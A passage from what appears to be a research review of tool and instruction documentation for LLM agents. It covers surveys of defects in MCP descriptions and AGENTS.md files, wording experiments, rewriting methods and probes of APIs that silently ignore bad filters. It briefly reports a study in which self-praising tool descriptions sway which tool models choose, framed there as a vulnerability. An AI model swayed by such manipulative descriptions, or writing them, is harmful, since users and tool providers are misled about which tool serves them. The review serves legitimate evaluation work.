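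The most common smell, in 94% of the files, was a lack of guidance to stop the agent from talking itself out of required steps, and 77% gave the agent no way to ask for human feedback. These instructions may be sensible for a long or risky job, but a skill that converts image files probably doesn't need them. Other smells are closer to the text defects that cause misunderstandings. For example, one skill for looking up software libraries was named `dig`, which could refer to many things.

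A survey can also report a smaller share of clean files just because it checks for more smells. If a detector wrongly reports each smell 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, a file with no smells has a 0.95⁶ (about 74%) chance of passing all six checks in one survey, but a 0.95²⁶ (about 26%) chance of passing all 26 in another.

Hong and colleagues detected five of their smells with simple scripts and the other 21 with a language model. On 53 files that two of them had labelled, the model had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed smells and false alarms) of 0.78 out of 1. This is accurate enough to show that smells are common, but the rates for individual smells are less reliable. The two researchers found that 57% of the 53 files lacked a needed output template, whereas the detector reported this for 25% of all 238 files. They found warnings buried in the text in 57% of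 the 53 files, whereas the detector reported them in 81% of all 238.

Hong and colleagues also followed 142 files through successive versions, up to June 2026, and found that maintainers rarely removed smells. This could be neglect, or the smells may have done no noticeable harm. They didn't test whether the smells affect agents, which they call an open question.

Repository instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, did somewhat better. Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, examined 100 of them from popular projects and found at least one of six smells in 91. The most common, which their detector reported in 62 files, was the repetition of formatting rules that another program already enforces. In addition, 42 files, some of them the same ones, had 200 lines or more, a limit the researchers took from Anthropic's advice. Both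 smells waste context, but neither makes a file unclear or wrong. (Whether such files help coding agents at all is a separate question.)

Contradictions were less common. The language model flagged conflicting instructions in 28 files, and one of the researchers reviewed them and confirmed 16. For example, the file for a project called inkline contains an instruction to put components in `packages/ui/components` and a later one to create each new component in `packages/components`. This 16% is probably the most useful figure in the survey for studying misreadings, because it counts a defect in the text itself and a person confirmed each case.

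### Comparing descriptions with code

The largest survey went beyond checklists and compared descriptions with the software itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, gathered 10,831 MCP servers from GitHub and four server directories. They extracted the tools from the source code, paired each description with the code behind it, and asked the language model gpt-4o-mini to list any problems. The model sorted similar problems together as it went. This produced 18 categories, grouped here by what is wrong with the text:

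| Kind of fault | Cases reported |
|---|---|
| Conflicts with the code | Wrong parameter meaning (3,449), behaviour the code lacks (572), wrong parameter type (203), inconsistent behaviour (72) |
| Leaves something out | Return values (3,093), when to use the tool (2,972), what a parameter means (1,285), some of the tool's behaviour (931), side effects (773), parameter type (14) |
| Hard to interpret | Confusing account of what the tool does (3,572) or when to use it (1,583), unclear boundaries (1,137), too many technical terms (467) |
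| Contains too much | Irrelevant details (2,904), useless qualifiers (324), repetition (154) |
| Shares its name with another tool | 7,894 |

The 3,449 cases where a description gives a parameter the wrong meaning are the most worrying, because an agent that follows the description will send a wrong value. That count is equal to 32% of the 10,831 servers, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it counts servers, tools or individual problems.

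Wang and colleagues report no check of the model's labels against human judgment, so it's hard to know how many of these cases are real. Finding a mismatch between a sentence and a piece of code requires comparing two things, as does finding a contradiction. In the AGENTS.md survey, the human reviewer rejected 12 of the 28 reported contradictions. The tasks and models differ, so that error rate doesn't carry over directly, but it's a good reason to treat 3,449 as a rough estimate until somebody checks a sample.

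Comparing descriptions with code also misses some errors. Many MCP servers pass requests on to an outside service, and the server's code may not show what that service does with a value. If a to-do service reversed its priority scale, the description would still match the server's code, but both would be wrong. Wang and colleagues didn't run the tools, and they acknowledge that their method misses some outdated descriptions.

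None of the other surveys measures outdated text directly either. Dos Santos and colleagues came closest by counting instruction files that nobody had changed since adding them. They found 24, all in projects where the code had changed since then, in two projects more than 1,500 times. Some of these files are probably out of date, but a file that lists only stable facts could stay accurate through many code changes.

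The two surveys of MCP descriptions differ widely on similar questions:

| Fault | Hasan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate guidance on when to use the tool | 89% of tools | 2,972 cases of no guidance and 1,583 of confusing guidance, equal to 27% and 15% of the number of servers |
| Parameters not adequately explained | 84% of tools | 1,285 cases of no explanation, equal to 12% of the number of servers |

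The samples and units differ, but the assessment methods probably explain much of the gap. Hasan and colleagues had their models grade every description on every component, so a component mentioned only briefly could still fail. Wang and colleagues let their model list whatever problems it found, and a model without a checklist can easily overlook missing information. The 97% figure therefore reflects a demanding standard as well as poor descriptions. Together, the two methods still found thousands of omissions, and brief descriptions like PayPal's are publicly available.

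### Tools with the same name

Repeated tool names were by far the most common problem in the larger survey. Wang and colleagues counted 7,894 of them, which they put at about 73% of their collection, and they blame generic names such as `read_file` and `get_data`. No tool author could find this problem by rereading a description, because a name like `read_file` is fine on its own and causes trouble only when an agent is connected to two servers that both use it.

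Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* calls the wider problem tool-space interference. It occurs when tools that are reasonable individually make an agent less effective together. The agent may take more steps, use more text, recover badly from errors or fail at the task. Clashing descriptions can cause interference, as can clashing names. For example, two servers might each describe their search tool as the place to look for documents.

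Most pairs of servers that share a tool name will never be connected to the same agent, so the 73% doesn't measure how often users run into this. A client can also put the server's name in front of each tool's name, which makes the names unique, though the agent still has to choose between similar tools. Wang and colleagues argue that repeated names lead models to choose arbitrarily, but their experiments don't test this. They gave every tool a random identifier, so that only the descriptions could influence the choice.

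### Do fuller descriptions help?

Hasan and colleagues use a tool that fetches share prices from Yahoo Finance to show how an omission in a description can affect an agent. The description lists a `period` parameter with values from one day to ten years, then adds "Either Use period parameter or use start and end." But it doesn't list start or end parameters or give a date format. In their scenario, a user asks what happened around last March, and the model uses `period` instead, requesting several years of prices. The call succeeds, so nobody notices the problem until answers slow down and costs rise.

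Another version of the server lists `start_date` and `end_date` and gives the format for both. With this version, the agent requests only the dates it needs. But the new description also drops `period`, so part of the improvement may come from removing that easier option.

To test fuller descriptions more widely, the researchers used MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 202 tools and 231 tasks in areas such as finance, navigation and web search. The language model GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the tools' descriptions according to the rubric. The researchers also ran each tool with at least one request that should succeed and one that should fail, and used the results to write the examples and complete the limitations. Median scores on the rubric rose from between 1 and 2 to nearly 5. This was expected, since the rewriting model followed the same rubric and was also one of the three judges.

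The effect on agents was much smaller:

| Model | Tasks completed, original → fuller | Average steps, original → fuller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% → 29.4% | 5.2 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% → 26.0% | 7.8 → 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% → 25.3% | 7.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% → 21.2% | 9.5 → 7.0 |

The median gain in success was 5.85 percentage points, and the average share of checks an agent passed per task rose by 15.12%. The median increase in steps was 67.46%. Across 24 combinations of model and task area, success rose in 13, fell in four, and did not change in six. The remaining combination failed to run.

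The increase in steps is less certain than it looks because, for the first three models, the researchers took the results for the original descriptions from the benchmark's own paper. Repeating those runs would have cost too much. They ran both versions under the same conditions only for Qwen3-Next, which completed significantly more tasks with the new descriptions and took about a quarter fewer steps. But its new descriptions were shorter than the other models', without parameter explanations or examples, because its context was smaller. The other models' extra steps may therefore come from the length of the full descriptions, from differences between the two sets of runs, or from both.

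The researchers also tried leaving out components in five combinations of model and task area, and no single selection of components was best in all five. In finance, GPT-4.1 completed 67.5% of tasks with only purpose and guidelines, against 57.5% with all components. In navigation, it did best with the full description. Dropping examples caused no statistically significant loss, but each combination had at most 55 tasks, so the test could have missed a moderate loss. In web search, GLM-4.5's success rate fell from 18.2% to 12.7% without examples, a difference of three tasks.

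The finance result shows why adding text can backfire. The guidelines for the share-price tool included the hard-to-guess fact that the end date should be one day later than expected. But the model-written limitations for the same tool included a remark that a "contradiction requires disambiguation" before anyone relies on the data, which gives an agent nothing to act on. A rubric that rewards including limitations can encourage sentences like this.

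### Which description a model prefers

Wang and colleagues tested how descriptions affect tool choice, again with gpt-4o-mini. For each of ten types of server, they generated descriptions that were good or bad on one quality at a time and kept the code the same. Each type got 100 requests, ranging from "Read file" to detailed ones with a file path and a reason.

| Quality | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor | Difference in points |
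|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: what the tool does and when to use it | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 |

The paper doesn't explain why the rates are all so low, but the eight rates add up to 89%, which would fit eight versions competing for each request. A clear description of the tool's function mattered most for vague requests, where it made a difference of 14.2 points. Completeness mattered more when the request was detailed.

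Every version ran the same code, so none of the choices was a mistake. The test measures which descriptions a model chooses, but not whether it then fills in the parameters correctly. The result for accuracy is especially hard to interpret because the model couldn't see the code and had no direct way of knowing which description was accurate. It may have preferred the accurate versions because they were more specific, in which case a specific but false description might have done just as well.

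In a second test, the researchers took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote the descriptions of one server in each group. The model chose the server with the rewritten descriptions 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The paper doesn't report how often the model chose that server before the rewrite, which would have been a better comparison. The rewritten descriptions were about as long as the originals, so length alone probably doesn't explain the result.

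However, the rewrites also added explicit statements of when to use the tool, and such statements can make a model more likely to choose a tool regardless of its quality. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* that some edits to a tool's description can drastically increase how often models use it, and they treat this as a vulnerability.

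## Experiments that change only the wording

The surveys show that faults in tool documentation are common, but not how much they affect agents. To measure that, researchers keep the tool, the tasks and the model the same, change only the text, and compare the results. Any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the text.

Huang (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind in *SPRING-5*. In one retail benchmark, the description of the order lookup tool includes a warning that order numbers begin with "#". With this description, the agent finished its tasks in the fewest calls possible. When Huang deleted the warning and its accompanying example, the number of calls rose to 17.4 times the minimum, counting each wrong answer as 25 calls.

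Deleting a fact from a description does more harm when the agent is unlikely to guess it. An agent has little chance of guessing the "#", but it can guess that a parameter called `city` takes the name of a city, so deleting that description would probably change nothing. This difference helps explain why results in this area vary so much.

### Removing descriptions

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, tested incomplete documentation on nine language models. They used 212 tasks and 551 tools from ToolBench, a benchmark built on public web services. GPT-4 first wrote complete documentation for the tools. The researchers then compared it with versions that lacked the parameter descriptions, the descriptions of what each tool does, or all descriptions. These are the completion rates for five of the models:

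| Model | Complete | No parameter descriptions | No tool descriptions | No descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.3% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 58.3% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 63.2% | 57.1% | 61.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4% | 48.7% | 52.9% | 45.6% |

Removing every description lowered the scores of all nine models by between 2.5 and 6.3 points. The researchers conclude that open models are more vulnerable than commercial ones, which can infer a tool's function from cues such as its name. GPT-4o's result fits this conclusion, but another of the three commercial models lost 5.9 points, a larger drop than five of the six open models had.

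For eight of the nine models, missing parameter descriptions did more harm than missing tool descriptions. That makes sense because a name like `get_weather` shows what the tool is for, but the name `format` doesn't show which formats the tool accepts.

Some models scored better with less text. Llama 3.1 8B completed more tasks without the tool descriptions than with complete documentation. Qwen2.5 72B and InternLM2.5 20B did better with no descriptions than with only the parameter descriptions missing. Chance probably moved the scores by a point or two, though the extra text may have distracted the models.

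If the documentation no longer answers a question, the agent has to use its default. The scores in this experiment therefore mainly show how well the models' defaults fit these tools, and they reveal little about misreading.

### Making the documentation false

In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) also added false information. They started with 600 runs for each of four models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-Plus and ToolLLaMA-v2. They edited the documentation in six ways and checked the parameters each model filled in against those in its original, correct run. The table gives the range across the four models for specification mismatches, where a value has the wrong type, range or format, and task deviations, where a value departs from what the user asked for.

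| Edit to the documentation | Specification mismatch | Task deviation |
|---|---|---|
| State the wrong data type | 20.5–24.0% | 14.2–49.0% |
| Use descriptions from unrelated tools | 2.0–4.5% | 11.7–27.8% |
| Swap the descriptions of two parameters | 0.5–3.0% | 6.5–21.5% |
| Remove descriptions of required parameters | 0.8–2.2% | 7.8–19.0% |
| Remove the examples | 1.7–3.5% | 11.5–20.5% |
| Change the order of the parameters | 0.7–2.8% | 9.8–20.7% |

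Wrong data types caused by far the most specification mismatches: 24.0% for GPT-4o-mini, 23.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 21.5% for ToolLLaMA-v2 and 20.5% for Qwen2.5-Plus.

The last row is a useful check on the others because reordering the parameters doesn't change any fact. Yet the two GPT models deviated from the task in about a fifth of runs. The rate was similar when the researchers left the documentation alone and changed only the spelling style of field names in the tools' results. These two models may therefore deviate about that often on any repeated run. A repeat with nothing changed would settle the question, but the results table doesn't include one. The effect of wrong types is much too large to be background variation of this kind, but the effect of swapped descriptions may not be.

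An agent can also fail in this experiment because it read the documentation correctly. Suppose the documentation of a to-do list tool wrongly gives the type of `priority` as text. An agent that believes it will send "4" in quotation marks instead of the number 4, and the study would count this as a failure because it differs from the original run. An agent that ignored the stated type and sent the number would pass, so a low failure rate can come from inattentive reading.

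*RubricRefine* (2026) describes a method that turns tool documentation into a list of pass-or-fail checks and corrects an agent's planned calls until they pass. In one test, the researchers replaced every parameter name in the documentation with `arg0`, `arg1` and so on, but left the tools unchanged. This harmed the method more than it harmed a simpler agent, which could often infer the correct usage anyway. The checks required the false names, so the method rewrote calls to use them.

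Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested newer models and damaged several kinds of input, including tool definitions. False tool descriptions, such as a claim that a file-reading tool could open only certain types of file, lowered the success of the model Hunyuan-3-High by 21.1 points. Removing a tool from the list lowered it by 5.3 points, and adding a tool that didn't exist lowered it by 4.3. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the fact that a tool with a false description still works, so the agent gets no error message.

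This explanation is plausible, but the sample had only 19 false descriptions. The 21.1 points are therefore a net loss of four tasks, and each of the two smaller figures is a net loss of one. Huang provides better evidence that such errors go unnoticed. In 2,644 runs with deliberately poor documentation, 54% of a GPT-5.6 model's wrong answers came without a rejected call, a refusal or a retry.

Xu and colleagues also read the transcripts of 30 runs in which another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed after they had damaged one of its inputs. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it didn't suspect the input in any of the 30. They examined only failures, though, so the sample excludes runs in which the agent noticed the damage and recovered.

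### Rewording that adds no facts about the tool

Faghih and colleagues gave models two copies of the same tool with different descriptions. Some edits only praised the tool or claimed that it was well maintained, without adding information about what it did. These edits could still greatly increase how often models chose that copy, although the size of the effect varied across the ten models tested.

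The order of the list also affected which tool the model used. When both copies had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The researchers therefore ran every comparison in both orders, as any experiment on tool choice should.

None of these choices was a misreading, since either copy could do the task. GPT-4.1 called at least one of the tools correctly about as often as before, so the edits changed which tool it chose but had little effect on how well it used the tool.

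Changing a tool's name can also affect a model's accuracy, even when the meaning stays the same. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) replaced names with synonyms, such as `calculate_separation_via_positions` for `calculate_distance_by_coords`. Models trained on worked examples relied more on the familiar names as training went on, while models trained by trial and reward kept their accuracy better.

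### Changing one kind of information at a time

Removing all descriptions doesn't show which parts of them matter. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the parts separately in *DOCSCHISEL*. They collected the documentation of 24,955 tools from 14 research datasets and identified 17 kinds of information in it, which they call fields.

| Field | Datasets that include it |
|---|---|
| Tool name, what the tool does | 14 |
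| Parameter names, parameter types | 13 |
| Parameter descriptions | 12 |
| Which parameters are required | 10 |
| Which parameters are optional | 7 |
| Task domain, such as email or calendars | 6 |
| Descriptions of returned values, their types, the tool's code | 5 |
| Names of returned values, usage examples, a template of the response | 4 |
| Default values of parameters | 3 |
| Usage guidance, invocation constraints | 2 |

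Usage guidance is advice on how to use a tool, and an invocation constraint is a condition or restriction on calling it. Both can keep an agent from doing something its user didn't want, but only two datasets include either of them. However, this counts datasets rather than tools, and a single dataset supplies about two-thirds of the tools. Research datasets may also omit information that companies include in their own documentation.

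The researchers tested the effect of each field using the 26 tools of WorkBench, a benchmark of simulated office work. They removed the field if the documentation had it, and wrote it themselves if it didn't. Changing one field moved the success rate up or down by an average of 6.34 points.

With GPT-4o, only six of the 17 fields affected success in the same direction on data analysis, email and calendar tasks. One of the six was invocation constraints, which raised success by 0.75 to 11.25 points when added. Marking which parameters are required raised success by 2.5 points in data analysis but lowered it by 5.61 in email. On the data analysis tasks, the effects of 12 of the 17 fields differed in direction between GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For instance, removing the labels for optional parameters lowered success for GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised it by 7.5 points for Claude Haiku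 4.5. Lu and colleagues conclude that no fixed format suits every agent.

That may be true, but the count of 12 is weak evidence for it. Suppose that no field had any real effect and that each result went up or down by chance. The three models would then agree on the direction with probability

2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

so about 17 × 3/4 = 12.75 fields would change direction, slightly more than the researchers found. For the three types of task, chance would give about four consistent fields, compared with the six observed.

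The average of 6.34 points has a similar problem. Because it ignores whether scores rose or fell, chance alone would make it greater than zero. For example, if 20 of a test's 100 tasks changed result between two runs with identical text, with gains and losses equally likely, the scores would differ by about 3.5 points on average. The paper describes no repeated runs for these one-field tests, so it's unclear how much of the 6.34 points comes from the text.

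### Rewriting documentation from failed runs

Lu and colleagues used these results to design DocsChisel, a program that rewrites the documentation for a particular agent. It works on one tool at a time:

1. The agent attempts a set of practice tasks with the original documentation.
2. A language model compares each failed run with the correct answer and identifies fields that may have caused the failure.
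3. The language model plans which fields to add, remove or reword.
4. It applies the plan to the original text. Starting from the original each time keeps the meaning from drifting over repeated rewrites.
5. The agent tries again with the new text. DocsChisel keeps this version as a candidate if the agent does at least as well as before on a separate set of validation tasks. The new failures go into the next round.
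6. After five rounds, DocsChisel picks the candidate with the highest validation score, or the shortest if there is a tie.

The program also records common failures and useful edits, and reuses these notes for other tools in the same domain. In an experiment on data analysis tasks, the notes made little difference after one round, but after five rounds the success rate was 76% higher with them than without.

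In the passport example, the practice tasks would include one where the agent sent priority 1 and the correct answer was 4. The language model could then add the missing sentence saying which end of the scale is urgent.

The researchers compared DocsChisel with two earlier methods, EasyTool and DRAFT. *EASYTOOL* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced EasyTool to shorten long documentation. A language model reduces each text to a brief statement of purpose and a list of functions, then adds an example scenario with parameter values for each function. DRAFT tries out a tool and revises its documentation based on the results.

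The test covered 74 tools and 829 tasks that the program hadn't used for rewriting. DocsChisel had the highest average success in every setting. It improved success by 95.89% over the original documentation, by 75.15% over the average of the two earlier methods, and by 46.11% over the better of them. These are relative gains, so going from 20% of tasks to 39% would be a 95% improvement. In one data analysis test, an agent based on GPT-4o completed only 56.25% of the tasks with DocsChisel's text.

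These results are much more reliable than the one-field tests, because the researchers repeated the rewriting three times and tested each version five times. The main weakness of the comparison is that the methods had different information. DocsChisel used the correct answers to its practice tasks, while EasyTool works from the existing documentation, and DRAFT from the documentation and the tool's responses. DocsChisel's advantage may come largely from these answers, which many organisations won't have for their own tools.

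Huang's main experiment gives some idea of how much extra information helps. It used 20 tools, each with one important fact missing or obscured in its documentation. Huang chose facts that a competent engineer wouldn't guess. A rewrite's score is the share of the gap it closed between performance with the damaged text and ideal performance.

| Rewriting method | Information available | Gap closed |
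|---|---|---|
| EasyTool | The damaged documentation | 1.0% |
| DRAFT | The tool's responses | 10.4% |
| A single rewrite | All practice runs | 32.9% |
| Repeated rewrites | All practice runs, with correct answers marked | 58.2% |

An accurate description written by hand closed about 98% of the gap in separate runs. Marking the correct answers seems to have helped a lot, although that method also used several rounds of rewriting. In another test, a single rewrite closed 14.2% of the gap when it was based on 20 practice runs and 34.0% when it was based on 172.

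Huang reimplemented EasyTool and DRAFT, so these scores don't replicate the original studies. Still, EasyTool's low score is easy to explain, because it only reorganises the text and can't add missing facts. EasyTool did well in its own tests, where the documentation was long and cluttered. On ToolBench, it shortened the average text from 2,530 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 748, and the success rate of an agent based on ChatGPT rose from 15.0% to 52.8%. Condensing seems to help when the important facts are present but hard to find in a long text.

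### Differences that could be chance

Language models can give different results from run to run on the same task, even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites measurements from 60,000 runs on a programming benchmark, in which the standard deviation of the score at temperature 0 was above 1.5 points. Xiong, Wang and colleagues ran their 212 tasks at temperature 0, but the small differences they found could still be due to chance.

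A simple calculation shows how large a difference has to be. Suppose that 10% of the 212 tasks come out differently when a model repeats them with identical text, with gains and losses equally likely. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of

√(0.10 / 212) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points

About one pair of runs in 20 would differ by more than 4.3 points by chance. GPT-4o lost 2.5 points, which is well within this range, while Qwen2.5 72B lost 5.1, which is outside it. The 10% is an assumption, but a difference of one or two points would be hard to interpret even if the true figure were 5%.

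The pattern across models is stronger evidence than any single score. All nine models did worse without descriptions than with complete documentation, and for each of them this was the worst or nearly the worst condition. If each model had been equally likely to gain or lose, the chance of nine losses would be 1 in 512. The models were tested on the same tasks, so their results aren't fully independent, but it's fairly safe to conclude that removing descriptions did some harm. It's much less certain that it harmed GPT-4o in particular.

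Huang measured chance variation by testing the same text repeatedly. For a given tool, the cost in one test was usually between 0.64 and 1.56 times the cost in another. With the weaker of two models, about 12% of these comparisons looked like an improvement of at least 10%. The experiment also had too few tools to distinguish methods with similar scores, so DRAFT's lead over EasyTool in the table above may be due to chance.

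More runs reduce the problem, but the number needed rises quickly as the improvement gets smaller. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. Repeating runs also can't show whether the result would hold for different tasks or tools; testing that would require a larger benchmark.

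### Using the same text with another model

DocsChisel writes a separate text for each agent, and Lu and colleagues report no test in which one model used the text written for another. Their results therefore don't show whether a company that tuned its documentation to one model would have to start again when it switched models.

In the EasyTool study, ChatGPT wrote shortened tool instructions that also helped other models. GPT-4's success rate on ToolBench rose from 46.0% to 70.0%, and that of the much smaller Mistral 7B rose from zero to 47.0%. But the instructions were general summaries that ChatGPT hadn't adjusted to any one model's mistakes.

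A model also does not seem to work best with text it wrote itself. When Lu and colleagues varied which model rewrote the text, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 21.25% of tasks with GPT-4o's version, 35.63% with GLM-5's and 56.25% with Claude Haiku 4.5's.

Stronger models can also make a correction unnecessary. For four of Huang's 20 tools, the damaged documentation raised the weaker model's cost to between 4 and 18 times the ideal, but the stronger model solved the tasks at close to the ideal cost, apparently because it could work out what the text left out.

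This suggests that facts carry over from one model to another better than emphasis does. The description has to mention the "#" in an order number for any model that can't discover it some other way. The effect of praise, examples or a longer description varies between models, as Faghih and colleagues found for tool choice and Hasan and colleagues found when they left out parts of a description. When changing models, it would be sensible to keep the facts and test the rest again.

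### Better reading or a better prompt

An agent can succeed more often after a rewrite without understanding the tool any better. Suppose most test tasks involve urgent items, and a rewriting program adds the sentence "Set priority to 4". The score would rise, but the agent still wouldn't know what 4 means and would mark routine tasks as urgent too. DocsChisel could add such a sentence, because it selects texts by their success on validation tasks and doesn't separately check whether each statement is true. Holding back the test tasks protects against this only if they differ enough from the practice tasks.

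Benchmark scores can also mislead. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) audited four families of tool-use benchmarks and found incorrect reference answers and scoring rules that depended on particular strings of text. Under such a rule, rewritten documentation could raise an agent's score by leading it to phrase its answer in the expected way, without improving its use of the tool.

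Conversely, text can control what an agent does with little effect on its score. *The Default Trap* (2026) gave agents written priorities for which information to look up first. For a Gemini model on airline tasks, the priorities completely determined what it looked up first. Yet the model completed 30.8% of tasks without priorities and 30.8% or 33.3% with them, depending on the version, because success depended on many later steps.

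Even an accurate correction can make a description a worse prompt. In one of Huang's tests, a rewriting program added a true statement that a search tool rejects requests for regions the user has no permission to see. Some of the agent's calls then went to a neighbouring tool for checking permissions. This affected only 11 of 388 calls in the worst run, and it happened only when the agent had several tools to choose from, so testing one description at a time would have missed it.

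The best evidence in these experiments that agents read tool descriptions comes from Huang's hand-written ones. They closed nearly the whole gap and added facts that an agent would be unlikely to guess. Two engineers had checked that the descriptions explained the rule without giving away the answers. When a model fails without such a fact and succeeds with it, it most likely read the fact and used it.

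## Tests of the documentation against the running tool

To find out whether a tool's documentation is true, somebody has to call the tool and compare its behaviour with the text, because an experiment on wording can show only which of two texts helps an agent more.

Documentation has to be tested against the real tool. Web services change and go offline, which makes tests on them hard to repeat, so researchers often use simulated services instead. StableToolBench, for example, supplements ToolBench's real services with stored responses and a language model that imitates the services. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simulator produces responses that fit the documentation, and that no documentation warns that a service will silently discard a filter. An agent that does well on the simulated tool can therefore still fail on the real one.

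### A filter that the service ignores

Li and colleagues sent four calls to a commercial service that searches for people by job and employer. The calls differed only in how two filters were written, and all four returned a success code with no error message.

| Seniority | Number of employees | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
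| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

The service uses `vp` for vice presidents and a comma for ranges, so `51,200` means 51 to 200 employees. Its schema declares seniority only as text, so `vice_president` passes validation but matches nothing. An agent that sent that value would conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents.

The hyphen in the third call instead made the service discard the size filter and return 160,884 people, the same number as without the filter. This is probably more dangerous than returning an empty list, which may make an agent suspicious, because the records look like a normal answer.

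### How the probe works

No single response reveals that a service has dropped a filter, so the researchers' method, SilentProbe, compares several calls for each parameter:

1. A base call leaves the parameter out. The researchers send it twice to see whether the result is stable.
2. A second call adds a valid value for the parameter.
3. A third call alters that value in a way a language model plausibly might, for instance with a synonym, capital letters or a hyphen in place of a comma.

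The probe then compares the number of results and the identity of the first five.

| What the altered call returns | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| An error | Honest error |
| The same as the valid value | The service understood the variant |
| Nothing, although the valid value found something | Silent failure: the service didn't recognise the value |
| The same as the base call | Silent failure: the service dropped the filter |
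| Anything else | Silent failure: the service took the value to mean something else |

Live services make such comparisons noisy. One search returned 3,216,043 results and, two calls later, 3,216,042, so the probe allows for small changes. One vendor used the same error code for "too many requests" as for a bad parameter, so the researchers repeated every rejected call before counting it.

They started with 135 parameters and excluded 42 because even a valid value left the result unchanged. Such a parameter may make no difference to that search, or the service may always ignore it, so the true rate of silent failure could be higher than measured. They excluded another 22 because the service rejected the supposedly valid value, which left 71.

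### Errors and silent failures

The researchers reached 27 vendors through Monid, a company that sells access to many services through one interface. They scored 219 altered calls, and the services interpreted 47 correctly. Of the other 172, 111 broke a constraint that the documentation stated in machine-checkable form, and all of these correctly returned an error. The remaining 61 broke a constraint stated only in prose, and 44 of them failed silently.

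The perfect score mainly shows that a validator enforces what the schema contains. Monid checks each call against the schema before passing it on, and this check produced 110 of the 111 errors. An agent that connects directly to a vendor gets the same protection only if the vendor or the agent's own software also validates calls. The 44 silent failures are better evidence about the vendors, because Monid's check let those calls through.

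Careless vendors might both write poor schemas and handle errors badly, which would produce the same pattern. An appendix with results for each vendor gives some evidence against this. At one vendor, all 12 calls that broke a prose-only constraint failed silently, while all 12 that broke a machine-checkable one produced an error. At another, 7 of 19 calls that broke a prose-only constraint failed silently, compared with none of 35 that broke a machine-checkable one. The appendix doesn't quite match the main results, with 64 silent failures in 82 prose-only cases, and three vendors account for 35 of those 64. The contrast between schema and prose is therefore convincing, but the exact rate of silent failure is a poor guide to services in general.

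Monid's validator returned error messages that named the faulty parameter and listed the legal values, which an agent can use to correct its call. The vendors' own error messages contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

All four researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. They argue that the findings reflect badly on Monid's suppliers and don't favour Monid, but Monid validates calls, so it benefits from evidence that validation works. The sample covers only services that are available through Monid, read data and cost at most two cents per call, so it contains no tools that send messages, make payments or delete files.

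*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) provides independent evidence from tests of 15 public research services, run without Monid. Ten services ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. Three silently dropped a filter when its value contained a typing error, such as a bad date. Eleven of the 15 had at least one silent fault, so the problem extends beyond Monid's suppliers.

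Some faults arise in the software between the agent and the service. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 scientific tools. They traced 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper, the software that adapts an API for agents. One database shows the predicted activity of antimicrobial peptides on its website, but its API omits those fields. So documentation that is accurate for the website can be wrong for the agent. The researchers chose tools they suspected had faults, so their count doesn't show how common such faults are.

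### How many constraints are only in prose?

Li and colleagues also checked 2,501 published API documents in the OpenAPI format, a standard way to describe web services. Of the 721,320 parameters in these documents, 7.5% had a list of allowed values and 15.2% had at least one machine-checkable constraint of any kind. A missing constraint isn't always a defect, since a parameter for a person's name, for instance, may have no limits worth declaring.

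In 40.1% of the documents, the prose stated at least one constraint that the schema omitted. But the documents averaged 288 parameters, so a few gaps are enough to put a document in this group. Only 0.3% of the parameters had allowed values listed only in prose, and 1.6% had a format given only in prose. Prose-only lists were more common among the endpoints available through Monid, at 2.4%. The researchers suggest that programs generate many public schemas from source code, which already contains the allowed values, while people write descriptions for agents by hand. If so, tools made for agents may have more of these gaps than older APIs do.

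### Twelve models and an undocumented list

The researchers then gave 12 language models ordinary requests, such as "Find engineers at US companies." The parameter for a person's department had the description "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." The researchers found that the service accepts 18 terms for this parameter, including 'executive'. It accepts `hr` but not `human_resources`, and `it` but not `security`. The descriptions of two other parameters listed all their values.

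| What the description contains | Silent failures with the published schema | Silent failures with the list in the schema |
|---|---|---|
| One example | 88 of 88 | 0 of 89 |
| The full list | 9 of 178 | 1 of 176 |

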